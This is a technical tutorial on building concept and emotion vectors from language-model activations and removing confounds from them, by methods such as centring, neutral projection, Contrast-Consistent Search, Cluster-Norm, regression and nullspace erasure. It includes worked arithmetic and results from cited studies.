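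In spaces this large, classifiers can also separate classes that do not really differ. Braun compared directions for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. For behaviors that were hard to steer, the two classes often overlapped along the difference in means but not along the linear discriminant. But Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used to compute the discriminant. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate any labeling perfectly, including a random one. Checking whether the separation is real requires texts that were not used to fit the classifier.

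With fewer texts than dimensions, C also has no inverse. The usual solution is to add a constant to its diagonal, but the direction then depends on the size of the constant. In the grief example, adding 1 moves the direction from (0.78, −0.62) to (0.93, −0.37), and a very large constant moves it back to the difference in means. A report of a covariance-corrected vector should therefore include the constant.

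### Which tokens and which layer

A 300-word story produces several hundred activations at each layer. Scherbakov and colleagues discard the first 50 tokens of each story and average the rest. The opening of a story often sets the scene before the concept appears, so its tokens may add more noise than information. In many models, the first token also has an unusually large activation regardless of what the text is about.

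Activations are averaged within each story first and then across stories, so every story has equal weight. Pooling all the tokens would give longer stories more influence.

Averaging over tokens suits a concept that runs through the whole text, but it dilutes one that appears briefly. If a threat raises the score by 3 on 20 tokens out of 250, the average rises by only 0.24. The last token's activation can reflect the whole text, but it also depends on what that token is, often a period, and on which word is likely to follow. It is usually best to score new texts with the same rule used to build the vector.

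Researchers usually start with the middle layers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the vectors for 20 emotions at four of SmolLM2-1.7B's 24 layers. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.41 at layer 18 and 0.93 at layer 24. Jeong chose the middle layer because vectors for different emotions should differ.

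A low cosine is a reasonable first filter, but it doesn't prove quality, because noise also makes vectors differ. Jeong also subtracted neutral texts, so part of the similarity at every layer may come from the general difference between emotional and neutral writing.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), a later study of twelve models, used the same criterion and selected layers between 35% and 58% of the way through the model. Scherbakov and colleagues chose layers by accuracy instead and got a similar range: layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 42 in gemma-2-9b.

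The best layer also depends on the formula. In the study of conflicting instructions, accuracy peaked at layer 14 for the difference in means, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for the covariance-corrected difference. Comparing formulas at a single layer can therefore favor one by accident. The texts used to choose the layer should be separate from those used in the final test, because the best of 32 results is partly due to chance.

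### The text around the example

Researchers can give a model the same story as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply. Scherbakov and colleagues tried five formats, two of which also described the contrast before the story. They added the same words to both sides of a pair and averaged activations over only the story's tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different formats was 0.92 to 0.97.

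The format mattered most for concepts about how a response is written, such as verbosity versus terseness or calibrated certainty versus false precision, and least for contrasts such as comforting versus tormenting. The researchers' explanation is that a new format changes the register of the text, and directions that encode register rotate with it. Someone who wants to measure verbosity in chat answers should therefore put the examples in the assistant's turn as well.

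Braun's results look very different, perhaps because the prompts varied in more than their surrounding text. Seven types of prompt gave vectors for the same behavior with average cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Some types added an instruction or sample answers that encouraged the behavior on one side and discouraged it on the other, which made the added text part of the contrast. For some, the activation came from the answer itself rather than just before it.

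### How many texts

A vector can classify well even when it is built from too few examples for its direction to be stable. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from only 8 stories per side. These vectors separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors built independently for the same concept had a median cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

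| Stories per side | How the researchers drew them | AUROC | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Each side separately | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | Each side separately | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | In matched pairs | – | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | In matched pairs | – | 0.994–0.995 |

The cosines follow a simple rule. If each story adds independent noise, two vectors built from n stories per side should have a cosine of about

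n / (n + k)

where k is the number of stories at which the noise is as large as the signal. A k of 11 fits the first two rows, giving 0.42 and 0.92. The last two rows need a k of only about 3.

The difference is probably due to pairing. Two stories from the same setup share much of their noise, and the shared part cancels when both are in the sample. By this estimate, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 210 stories per side if the researcher draws the sides separately, but fewer than 60 if the researcher keeps pairs together.

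These are medians, and some concepts need many more texts. Directions converged more slowly when the two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were all among the slowest 5% of the 1,036 pairs in every model. A pilot can identify such cases, because pairs with a low AUROC at 8 stories per side also tended to have less stable directions (rank correlation 0.77 to 0.82).

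For most of the 36 behaviors, Braun found that 150 pairs of multiple-choice answers were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. This similarity is somewhat inflated because the 500 pairs included the same 150. When the prompts contained instructions to show or avoid the behavior, most vectors passed 0.95 with only 10 pairs. This may just be because similar instructions recur from pair to pair, since a confound shared by all the examples can also make a vector stable.

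### When several settings change at once

Jeong's later study also tested how much emotion vectors depend on the extraction method. In *comprehension* mode, the model reads prewritten passages. In *generation* mode, it writes stories about each emotion, and the researcher records its activations as it writes.

For each extraction, Jeong computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors, then compared the extractions by the rank correlation of their cosines. A correlation of 1 means two extractions rank the emotion pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated. The tests used two instruction-tuned models.

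| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction mode | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings within the generation mode | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Numerical precision, 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Mode and precision together | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The eight settings in the second row changed as a bundle:

- the number of prompts, five or one
- the number of samples, ten or one
- whether the model picked its words at random or always took the likeliest
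- the maximum length, 256 tokens or 100
- the token, from the middle of the story or the end
- the layer, the middle one or the one that best separated the emotions
- whether the prompt used the chat format
- whether Jeong subtracted the average for neutral stories or for all emotions

We therefore can't tell from the near-zero correlations which setting was responsible. The number of samples alone might explain them. If vectors from eight stories per side agree as poorly as those in *Feature Stories*, a vector from a single sample will be mostly noise.

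The comparison in the first row also involves more than a change of mode. For the passages, Jeong used the last token, the best-separating layer and the average of all emotions. For the stories, Jeong used a token from the middle, the middle layer and the neutral average. The texts also differed, so this isn't a clean test of reading against writing.

The precision comparison is the closest to a controlled one, because the eight settings stayed the same. But each version of the model wrote its own stories, and the 8-bit version can write different ones. The result therefore reflects both rounding errors in the activations and any change in the text. Running both versions on the same texts would separate the two effects.

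Jeong's 50 stories per emotion may also include many duplicates. The model wrote them from five templates and always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt would always produce the same story. Unless the prompts varied in some other way, each emotion had only five distinct stories.

The last row is another reason to suspect noise. In Mistral, agreement was higher after changing both mode and precision (0.41) than after changing either one alone (0.09 and 0.22). If each change simply moved the geometry further from its starting point, changing both should give the lowest agreement. The study doesn't include a repeat with fresh stories under identical settings, which would show how much disagreement arises by chance.

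The correlations show that two studies can both call their method "generation-based" and still get almost completely different results for which emotions resemble each other. But when the passages and all the settings were fixed, models from five families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Part of that agreement may come from the shared passages, since an odd passage can affect every model in a similar way.

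To test whether a setting matters, a researcher should first build the vector twice, using the same settings but separate sets of texts. The cosine between those two vectors is the benchmark for every later comparison, each of which should change only one setting.

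## Cancelling shared variation by centring, contrast and projection

A stable vector can still contain a lot that is unrelated to its concept. For example, Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors all come from short stories written by one language model, and the activations reflect that shared form and source as well as the emotion. Researchers can remove a confound directly if they can label it, but the methods below don't need labels. They estimate the unwanted part from what the texts for many concepts share, or from how texts without the concept differ from one another.

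### Subtracting the average of all concepts

Let μ_c be the average activation on the texts for concept c. Suppose it is the sum of a part s that is the same for every concept and a part d_c that is specific to this one. The average over all concepts is then μ̄ = s + d̄, where d̄ is the average of the specific parts, and

v_c = μ_c − μ̄ = (s + d_c) − (s + d̄) = d_c − d̄

*Centring* subtracts the mean of a set of vectors from each vector, which removes what they share without the researcher having to identify it. Gangloff centred the vectors for 201 mathematical concepts because vectors built against a single set of baseline texts had a large component in common. The wider problem is called *anisotropy*, where a model's representations tend to cluster around one direction.

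With unnormalised dot products, centring the scores gives the same result as centring the vectors. For a text with activation a, the researcher computes the dot product with every concept's uncentred mean and subtracts the average of these scores:

a · μ_c − (average of a · μ_k over all concepts k) = a · μ_c − a · μ̄ = a · (μ_c − μ̄)

This subtraction lowers every concept's score for a given text by the same amount, so the highest-ranked concept for that text stays the same. The amount differs from text to text, so the subtraction can change which of two texts scores higher on grief.

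The equivalence fails if the researcher scales the vectors to equal length before subtracting. Take two concept means, (4, 3) and (0, 3), where the second coordinate is the shared part. Their average is (2, 3), so centring gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which removes the shared part. Scaled to length 1, the means are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.4, 0.8). Subtracting this average from the first mean leaves (0.4, −0.2). A text that has only the shared property, at (0, 3), scores −0.6 along this direction when it should score 0. The researcher should therefore centre the vectors first and rescale them afterwards.

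The activations of the scored texts also have a large common part, which centring the concept vectors does not remove. This common part does little harm to dot products, because it adds the same constant to every text's score on a given vector, but it can hide most of the differences between texts when the scores are cosines.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 2 models, which come in three sizes, each with a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. At each size, Hollowell computed the average cosine of each of the tuned version's 171 emotion vectors with each version's activations on 500 neutral dialogues. The correlation between the two versions' 171 averages was above 0.99 at every size. When Hollowell subtracted each version's mean activation, the correlation was 0.83 in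 the smallest models, −0.12 in the middle ones and 0.95 in the largest. A few dimensions with very high variance caused the disagreement in the middle pair. Someone who saw only the uncentred cosines would have concluded that tuning left these readings almost unchanged at every size.

### What subtraction leaves behind

Centring cancels a confound only to the extent that all the concepts share it equally. Suppose that, on the axis for ornate style, the grief stories average 0.6 and the whole collection averages 0.1. Subtracting the collection's mean leaves a component of 0.5 along that axis in the grief vector. A text with ornateness of strength 3 then scores 1.5 on the grief vector, before any rescaling, from its style alone.

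Centring can also give a concept a style component that it didn't have. If the boredom stories average 0 for ornateness and the whole collection averages 0.1, the centred boredom vector has −0.1, and ornate writing will slightly lower the boredom score. Centred vectors add up to zero over the whole collection, so if some have a positive style component, others must have a negative one.

Centring is one form of *contrastive normalisation*, which subtracts the statistics of a comparison set, and sometimes divides by them, so that whatever the concept and the comparison set share cancels out. The comparison set can also be a single related concept. If the anger stories average 0.55 for ornateness, subtracting the anger vector from the grief vector leaves only 0.05 of ornateness, a tenth of what centring left, but the score then measures grief relative to anger.

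Centring does little to remove vocabulary as a confound, because each concept has its own words. Gangloff's centred vectors separated texts about a concept from all other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the model and layer. Vectors built in the same way from word counts, without any language model, reached 0.98. The centred vectors could therefore have achieved their result by representing only which words tend to occur with each concept.

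### Projecting out the variation in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues added a second step to remove some of what centring leaves. Texts without any emotion still differ from one another in topic, length, formatting and so on. If an emotion vector points partly along the directions in which such texts differ most, that part is probably not about emotion. *Neutral projection* removes it as follows:

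1. Collect neutral texts and record one activation for each, using the same layer and token rule as for the concept texts.
2. Subtract the average of these activations and compute their principal components p₁, p₂, and so on. These are perpendicular directions of length 1, in order of how much the neutral texts vary along them.
3. Keep the first K components that together account for at least 50% of the variance. If the shares are 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, for example, K is 3.
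4. Subtract the concept vector's projection on each component that was kept:

v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − … − (v · p_K)p_K

5. Rescale v′ to length 1 if the scores call for unit vectors.

The cleaned vector is perpendicular to all K components, so variation along them no longer affects a text's dot product. Removing the components from every text's activation instead of from the vector would give the same dot products.

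Neutral projection doesn't replace centring. Principal components describe how the neutral texts differ from their average, so they don't capture a property that all the texts share equally. Van der Ben and colleagues describe projecting neutral components out of plain averages, without subtracting a baseline. This does not affect their main results, because analyzing how the 171 vectors differ from one another subtracts their average anyway. But anyone who scored texts with one of these vectors would also be measuring whatever all the stories share.

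The choice of neutral texts determines what the projection can remove. Hollowell's replication of the Anthropic study used 500 neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, five for each of the 100 topics in the emotion stories. *Reading Between The Lines* used 250 neutral stories, and van der Ben and colleagues used 40. Forty texts give at most 39 components, in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the vectors come from stories, neutral stories are a closer match than dialogues. Dialogues in an assistant's even tone may vary a lot in topic but hardly at all in literary style. Style would then not be among the leading components, and the projection would leave it in the vectors.

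A confound in the emotion stories themselves can remain after the projection for the same reason. Van der Ben and colleagues got their arousal results from vectors that had already gone through the projection, yet those results still depended on which model wrote the stories.

### Raw and cleaned vectors

In Hollowell's replication on the largest base model, Gemma 2 27B, the projection removed 18% of the raw emotion vectors' total squared length. Removing 100 components from a random direction in this 4,608-dimensional space would take away only about 2%, so the emotion vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of neutral text. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length still has a cosine of 0.91 with its raw version.

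The table shows how the projection affected the correlations between the vectors' first two axes of variation and human ratings of valence and arousal. The lower rows use vectors built from the models' word embeddings.

| Vectors | Valence, raw | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, raw | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 27B, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Base 27B, embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 | 0.282 | 0.179 |
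| All six models, embeddings | 0.029–0.380 | 0.479–0.507 | 0.193–0.325 | 0.125–0.179 |

At layer 31, both correlations improved slightly. Only 45 of the emotions had ratings, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.720 runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so a gain of 0.04 is weak evidence that the cleaned vectors are better.

The later study across six models found much larger changes in the embeddings. In the four smaller models, the raw valence correlation was close to zero, at 0.029 to 0.074. Removing three components, which accounted for half the variance in the neutral dialogues, raised it to about 0.5. Hollowell suggests that the first axis before cleaning mostly reflected generic properties of the tokens. Valence could already have been present on a later axis of the raw vectors, which became the first once the larger, irrelevant axis was removed.

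The arousal correlation fell in all six models. One possible reason is that some neutral dialogues are livelier or more urgent than others, so projecting out their main directions of variation also removes some arousal. Arousal may instead have moved from the second axis to the third, in which case the vectors would still contain it. A researcher who reported only valence would have seen the projection improve the results and missed the drop in the arousal correlation.

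Hollowell thinks the removed components most likely encode word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain. A simple way to find out is to read the neutral texts that score highest and lowest on each component. A component that separates long texts from short ones is probably safe to remove, but one whose highest- or lowest-scoring texts are sad is not.

At least one conclusion from the six models did not depend on cleaning the vectors. The first axis accounted for less of the variation among emotions in larger models, by 4.6 to 4.9 percentage points with cleaned vectors and 4.8 to 5.5 with raw ones. Reporting both versions takes almost no extra work.

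*Reading Between The Lines* offers limited evidence that the projection helps. The researchers ranked 23 emotions by their scores on new stories. With vectors cleaned by projection, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 for guessing. This shows that the cleaned vectors distinguish emotions, but showing that the cleaning helped would require comparing 3.9 with the average rank from the raw vectors.

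### When the projection removes too much

Neutral projection relies on the neutral texts not varying along the concept. In the flawed grief vector from earlier, (0.8, 0.6), the first coordinate is grief and the second is ornate style. If the neutral texts varied only in style, their main component would be (0, 1), and removing it would leave (0.8, 0), which correctly points along grief alone.

But suppose the more ornate neutral texts also tend to be a little wistful, with autumn evenings and empty houses, so that the main component is (0.6, 0.8). The vector's projection on it is

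0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

Subtracting 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) from (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.224, −0.168), which has length 0.28. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). Style now lowers the grief score by as much as it raised it before.

| Text | Position | Original (0.8, 0.6) | Over-corrected (0.8, −0.6) | Grief only (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no grief | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, much grief | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
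| Ornate, no grief | (0, 3) | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Ornate, much grief | (2, 3) | 3.4 | −0.2 | 2 |

After the over-correction, an ornate text full of grief scores below a plain text with none, because the cleaned vector has to be perpendicular to the component. In this example the component contains only grief and style, so the vector can keep a positive grief weight only by offsetting it with a negative weight on style. A real activation space has many more dimensions over which to spread the offset, so the effect on any one of them is usually smaller.

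The share of the vector that the projection removes is a warning sign. In the example, the projection removes 0.96², or 92%, of the squared length, and rescaling hides the loss by stretching the small remainder back to full size. Researchers should record the share for each concept before rescaling, because an average loss of 18% could include a few concepts that lost most of their vector. They can also repeat the analysis with thresholds other than 50%, which is only a convention.

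Redrawing the neutral texts tests whether the result depends on the particular sample. Hollowell did this 500 times to check the finding that, in the 27B models, the emotion vectors begin at layer 23 to point toward the emotions' own names in the output vocabulary. Every draw gave the same layer. But all the draws came from the same 500 dialogues, so a component that mixes style with emotion throughout the set would recur each time. Ornate but neutral texts are a better test for such a component, because a vector like the one in the example would give them clearly negative scores.

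### Contrast-Consistent Search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which uses another form of contrastive normalisation. CCS looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true from false statements, without being told which are true. It uses pairs of texts that cannot both be true. For example, both texts might contain the same movie review, but one ends by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative".

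CCS trains a linear probe that turns an activation into a probability p of being true. For a pair x⁺ and x⁻, it minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is near 0. The total is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9.

A probe that detects only the final word "positive", not truth, would also score perfectly. To prevent this, CCS normalises the texts ending in "positive" and those ending in "negative" separately, subtracting each group's average activation from the activation of every text in it. The original version also divides by each group's standard deviation, giving z-scores. The final word has the same effect on every text in its group, so subtracting the average removes it. The difference between true and false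 texts remains, because "positive" is right for some reviews and wrong for others.

Subtracting each side's average works only because the two sides split the texts by something other than the concept. If every review were favorable, all the texts ending in "positive" would be true, and the subtraction would remove truth along with the word. If the two sides were grief texts and comparison texts, it would likewise remove the difference between their means.

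Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such one-sided sets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using solutions to school mathematics problems. When every training solution was correct, CCS did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But it did as well or better when every solution was wrong, which the simple arithmetic doesn't explain.

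### Distracting words and normalisation within clusters

Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that an irrelevant word can mislead CCS even after normalisation. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment by adding one random word, such as "banana", to the end of half the movie-review prompts and another, such as "shed", to the rest. In Mistral-7B, the probes' accuracy at identifying the sentiment was only 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Many had learned to tell the two random words apart.

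This is surprising because both texts in a pair end in the same random word, which should cancel. Laurito and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the random word combines with the answer. Suppose that, along some direction, "positive" moves the activation 3 further than "negative" does in prompts with "banana", but only 1 further in prompts with "shed". The average difference is 2, and subtracting it leaves a difference of +1 for the banana pairs and −1 for the shed pairs. The result is a clear two-way split with opposite values inside each pair, which is the pattern CCS is designed to find.

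Their solution, *Cluster-Norm*, normalises within groups of similar prompts:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. The answer and its truth have opposite effects on the two texts, so they roughly cancel, while the review and the random word remain.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

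If the clusters match the random words, subtracting each cluster's average difference takes 3 from the banana pairs and 1 from the shed pairs, which removes the distraction. Accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS, and from 0.51 to 0.81 for a simpler method that takes the first principal component of the differences within pairs. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 0.94. The test prompts received the ordinary normalisation, so the improvement comes from a better direction, not cleaner test data.

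The method allows clusters of as few as five pairs, which is risky because subtracting the average of five texts removes a fifth of each text's own signal. If half of all reviews are favorable, there is also a 1 in 16 chance that five random reviews are all favorable or all unfavorable, and then the normalisation removes truth from that cluster. A confound that varies smoothly, such as length, may not form clusters.

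*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS so easily picks up features other than the intended one. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one term of the formula at a time. On five datasets where the full method was 87–100% accurate, the second term alone gave 81–100%, and the first alone gave only 60–70%. The first term favors directions where the two probabilities add up to 1, but this also happens along any direction where the activations barely vary, because every text then gets about 0.5. The second term rules out such directions by favoring ones with high variance, whatever they represent.

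Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions where the sum of the two activations in a pair varies little compared with the activations themselves. This has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, unlike in CCS. Accuracy was similar to that of CCS. The datasets on which CCS was unreliable had pairs that differed in more than one clear way, so they need better examples rather than a better formula.

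Canavan and colleagues found that Cluster-Norm was not appreciably better than the original normalisation at handling a more realistic distraction. Each prompt contained a mathematics problem, two solutions, and a statement that a professor had given an answer matching one of them, chosen at random. Adding the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for unusual punctuation and less than 2 for a change of tense.

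Laurito and colleagues had improved accuracy on movie reviews that came with a fictional character's opinion. That opinion was always either positive or negative, which gives two obvious clusters. The professor's answer, however, is a different number in every problem and must be compared with the solutions to see which one it supports, which may be why the clusters were less distinct.

### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

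The last method uses a *sparse autoencoder* to clean the activations before the researcher computes a direction from them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The amount of each direction in an activation is called a *latent*. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 131,072 directions for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions.

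The researchers average each latent over the texts with the concept and over the comparison texts, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute differences. They set the others to zero, rebuild the activations, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Then they compute the difference in means as usual. Because rebuilding an activation is just a weighted sum, the result is

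v = (sum over the k latents of the difference in averages × the latent's direction) + (difference in average reconstruction error)

The method deletes the small differences between the two sets of texts and keeps the large ones. This helps if the noise consists of many small accidental differences, but it doesn't remove a large confound. For example, if the grief texts are elegies and the comparison texts are news reports, a latent for ornate style will have one of the largest differences, so the method will keep it.

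Zhao and colleagues judged the vectors by steering with them, on 50 prompts for each of six behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behavior. These are the averages over the six behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | No denoising | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 20% | 23% | 22% | 19% | 23% |
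| Linear probe | 17% | 14% | 14% | 16% | 12% |

The difference in means improved slightly at three of the four settings, and the linear probe got worse at all of them. The researchers report better results for both methods, but they compare the best of the four settings for each behavior with a single figure for the original vector. With 50 prompts, one answer changes the score by 2 percentage points, so choosing the best of four settings can easily produce a gain by chance.

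In a further experiment, steering success generally fell as the researchers added more of the discarded latents back, which supports the idea that these latents are mostly noise. These results all concern steering, and it remains unclear whether denoised vectors also give more accurate concept scores. The method also requires a trained autoencoder for the model, which many models don't have.

### Choosing among the methods

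The methods can be combined. Centring and neutral projection give the same result in either order, as long as the components stay the same and any rescaling comes last.

| Method | Removes | Assumes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring over all concepts | Whatever the texts for every concept share equally | A varied, balanced set of concepts | Style, vocabulary or plot that differs between concepts |
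| Subtracting a related concept | Whatever the two concepts' texts share | A comparison with the same confounds to the same degree | Any difference in the confounds; the score becomes relative to the other concept |
| Neutral projection | The main directions in which neutral texts differ | Neutral texts that vary in the confounds and not in the concept | Confounds that vary little in the neutral texts; may reverse the effect of a confound |
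| Normalising each side of a pair | The constant effect of the wording on each side | Sides that are independent of the concept | Effects of the wording that depend on the rest of the prompt |
| Normalising within clusters | Those combined effects too, if the clusters capture them | Confounds that form distinct groups, with enough texts in each | Smoothly varying confounds and those that clustering misses |
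| Sparse-autoencoder denoising | Many small differences between the two sets of texts | A good autoencoder, and a concept among the largest differences | Any confound that differs strongly between the sets |

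## Removing a named factor such as style, length or colour

Centring and neutral projection work without labels, but a researcher who can name a confound and measure it in each text can correct for it more directly. Software can count words or calculate the average sentence length, and a person or a language model can rate how ornate a text is.

A researcher can control for a named factor in four ways, listed here from the smallest change to the largest: compare only texts that match on the factor, subtract the factor's estimated effect from the scores, make the concept vector orthogonal to the factor's direction, or erase the factor from the activations. Any of these can also remove part of the concept if the texts express the concept partly through the factor.

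### Comparing within matched groups

Matching compares answers that are similar in the named factor, without changing the vector or the scores. Suppose one model's answers score higher for anger than another's but are also shorter. The researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar length, finds the difference in anger scores between the two models in each group, and averages these differences. The researcher excludes groups with answers from only one model.

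Matching prompts by length can discard most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model's activations on reasoning problems and factual questions. With one dataset of each kind, prompt length alone told them apart with an accuracy of 0.965. Pairing each problem with a question of almost the same length left only 20 examples. Nabi then pooled four datasets, which had 97,477 examples after duplicates were removed, and matched the two kinds of prompt within 10-token length bins. This left 400 examples, and the accuracy from length alone fell to 0.65.

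Chance accuracy is 50%, so even these bins left some difference in length. They also did not control for vocabulary, and a classifier using only word frequencies was still 96% accurate. Matching removes the factor that the researcher matched on and anything correlated with it.

### Regressing the score on the factor

Regression keeps all the texts and estimates the factor's effect instead. For two sets of outputs, the model is

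score = a + b × set + c × style

where "set" is 0 for one set and 1 for the other. The slope c says how much the score changes per unit of style among texts from the same set, and b is the difference between the sets at equal style.

Suppose the second set scores 0.50 higher for anger and is 2 units higher on a style scale, which measures how clipped the sentences are. Within each set, each additional unit of style goes with a 0.20 higher anger score. Style then accounts for 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 of the difference, and 0.10 remains.

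The slope has to be estimated within the sets, because fitting a single line through all the texts, without the "set" term, would attribute part of the difference between the sets to style. If the sets are equally large and style has a variance of 1 within each, that line has a slope of 0.225, and removing style with it leaves a difference of only 0.05 between the sets.

The result is also uncertain, because any error in the slope is doubled when the sets are 2 units apart. A slope anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30 would leave a difference anywhere between 0.30 and −0.10. Careless style ratings make the slope too shallow and the remaining difference too large. If half the variance of the ratings within each set is rating error, the fitted slope will be about 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the researcher will report a remaining difference of 0.30. If the sets hardly overlap in style, the regression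 also assumes that the straight line continues where there are no texts. Trying to match the sets first is worthwhile because it makes a lack of overlap obvious.

### Making the concept vector perpendicular to a style vector

Instead of correcting the scores, the researcher can correct the vector. With a concept vector v and a style vector s, the formula is

v′ = v − [(v · s) / (s · s)] s

Removing a named factor uses the same subtraction as neutral projection, but along a direction s that the researcher has chosen for its meaning. The best choice for s is the difference in means between texts that differ in style but not in the concept, such as ornate and plain texts without grief. The average ornate text and the average plain text then get the same score, because v′ · s = 0. A classifier's weights don't guarantee this, since they can point in a different direction from the difference in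 means. The unlabeled style axes in *Sampling Reveals Style* covered only 44% of the stylistic requests that eight annotators made, so many styles will still need example texts.

The correction only slightly weakens a vector's response to its concept if the overlap is small. In the earlier example, the perfect grief vector had a cosine of 0.3 to the ornateness direction, and an ornate text without any grief scored 0.9. Making the vector perpendicular to the ornateness direction lowers that score to 0, and the rescaled vector keeps 95% of its response to grief.

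*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) includes a toy test in which the researchers planted an unwanted topic in the training data, so the right answer is known. The topic weakened steering by 46% with the uncorrected vector and by 12% with the paper's correction, which keeps directions where the target concept varies and suppresses those it shares with other classes. The correction achieved most of the improvement that came from deleting the planted direction outright, as the formula above does if s is correct.

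With real texts, it can be hard to tell how much of the accuracy lost after removing a confound had depended on that confound. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) built a difference-in-means probe in the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.1 to separate sources that describe a sound method from sources that use technical jargon unsuited to the subject. The jargon versions were shorter, and length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81. They regressed length on the activations to find a length direction, projected it out, and rebuilt the probe. On a subject area not used in training, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

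The 0.13 drop may come partly from removing real signal that lay along the length direction. The venture capital texts are more informative, because length alone predicted no better than guessing on them (0.49). The corrected probes from the other two areas still reached 0.91 and 0.73 on those texts, so they must have detected something besides length.

Making two concept vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that the concepts are independent. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that steering with the vector for one behavior could still bring out another behavior, even after the first vector was made perpendicular to the second. Scores on perpendicular vectors can also be correlated if the two concepts tend to appear together in the texts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between scores for "coordination" and "power",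 and gives each concept its own coordinate so that a user can change one without the other. That solves a problem for steering, but for measurement the high correlation may be correct if people who coordinate others usually also have power over them.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Erasure changes the activations, so it affects every vector and score that the researcher computes from them. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP:

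1. Train a linear classifier to predict the factor from the activations.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until the classifiers do no better than guessing.

One round of removal is usually not enough. Suppose the coordinates are grief and ornateness, as before, ornate and plain texts differ on average by (0, 2), and grief and ornateness have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The classifier's direction is then (−0.62, 0.78). Removing it leaves each text's position along (0.78, 0.62), where the two groups still differ by 2 × 0.62 = 1.2 on average. A second round would remove this difference, but it would also remove the only remaining dimension, and with it all the information about grief.

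Real activation spaces have many dimensions, but INLP still removes far more of them than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) describes an attempt to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still do better than always choosing the most common category. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that projecting out a single direction, the difference in means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

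### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) explains why one well-chosen projection is enough. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If the groups share the same average activation, the classifier's average output is also the same for every group, and variation around that average can only increase the loss. If the average activations differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to beat a constant prediction.

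Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − μ)

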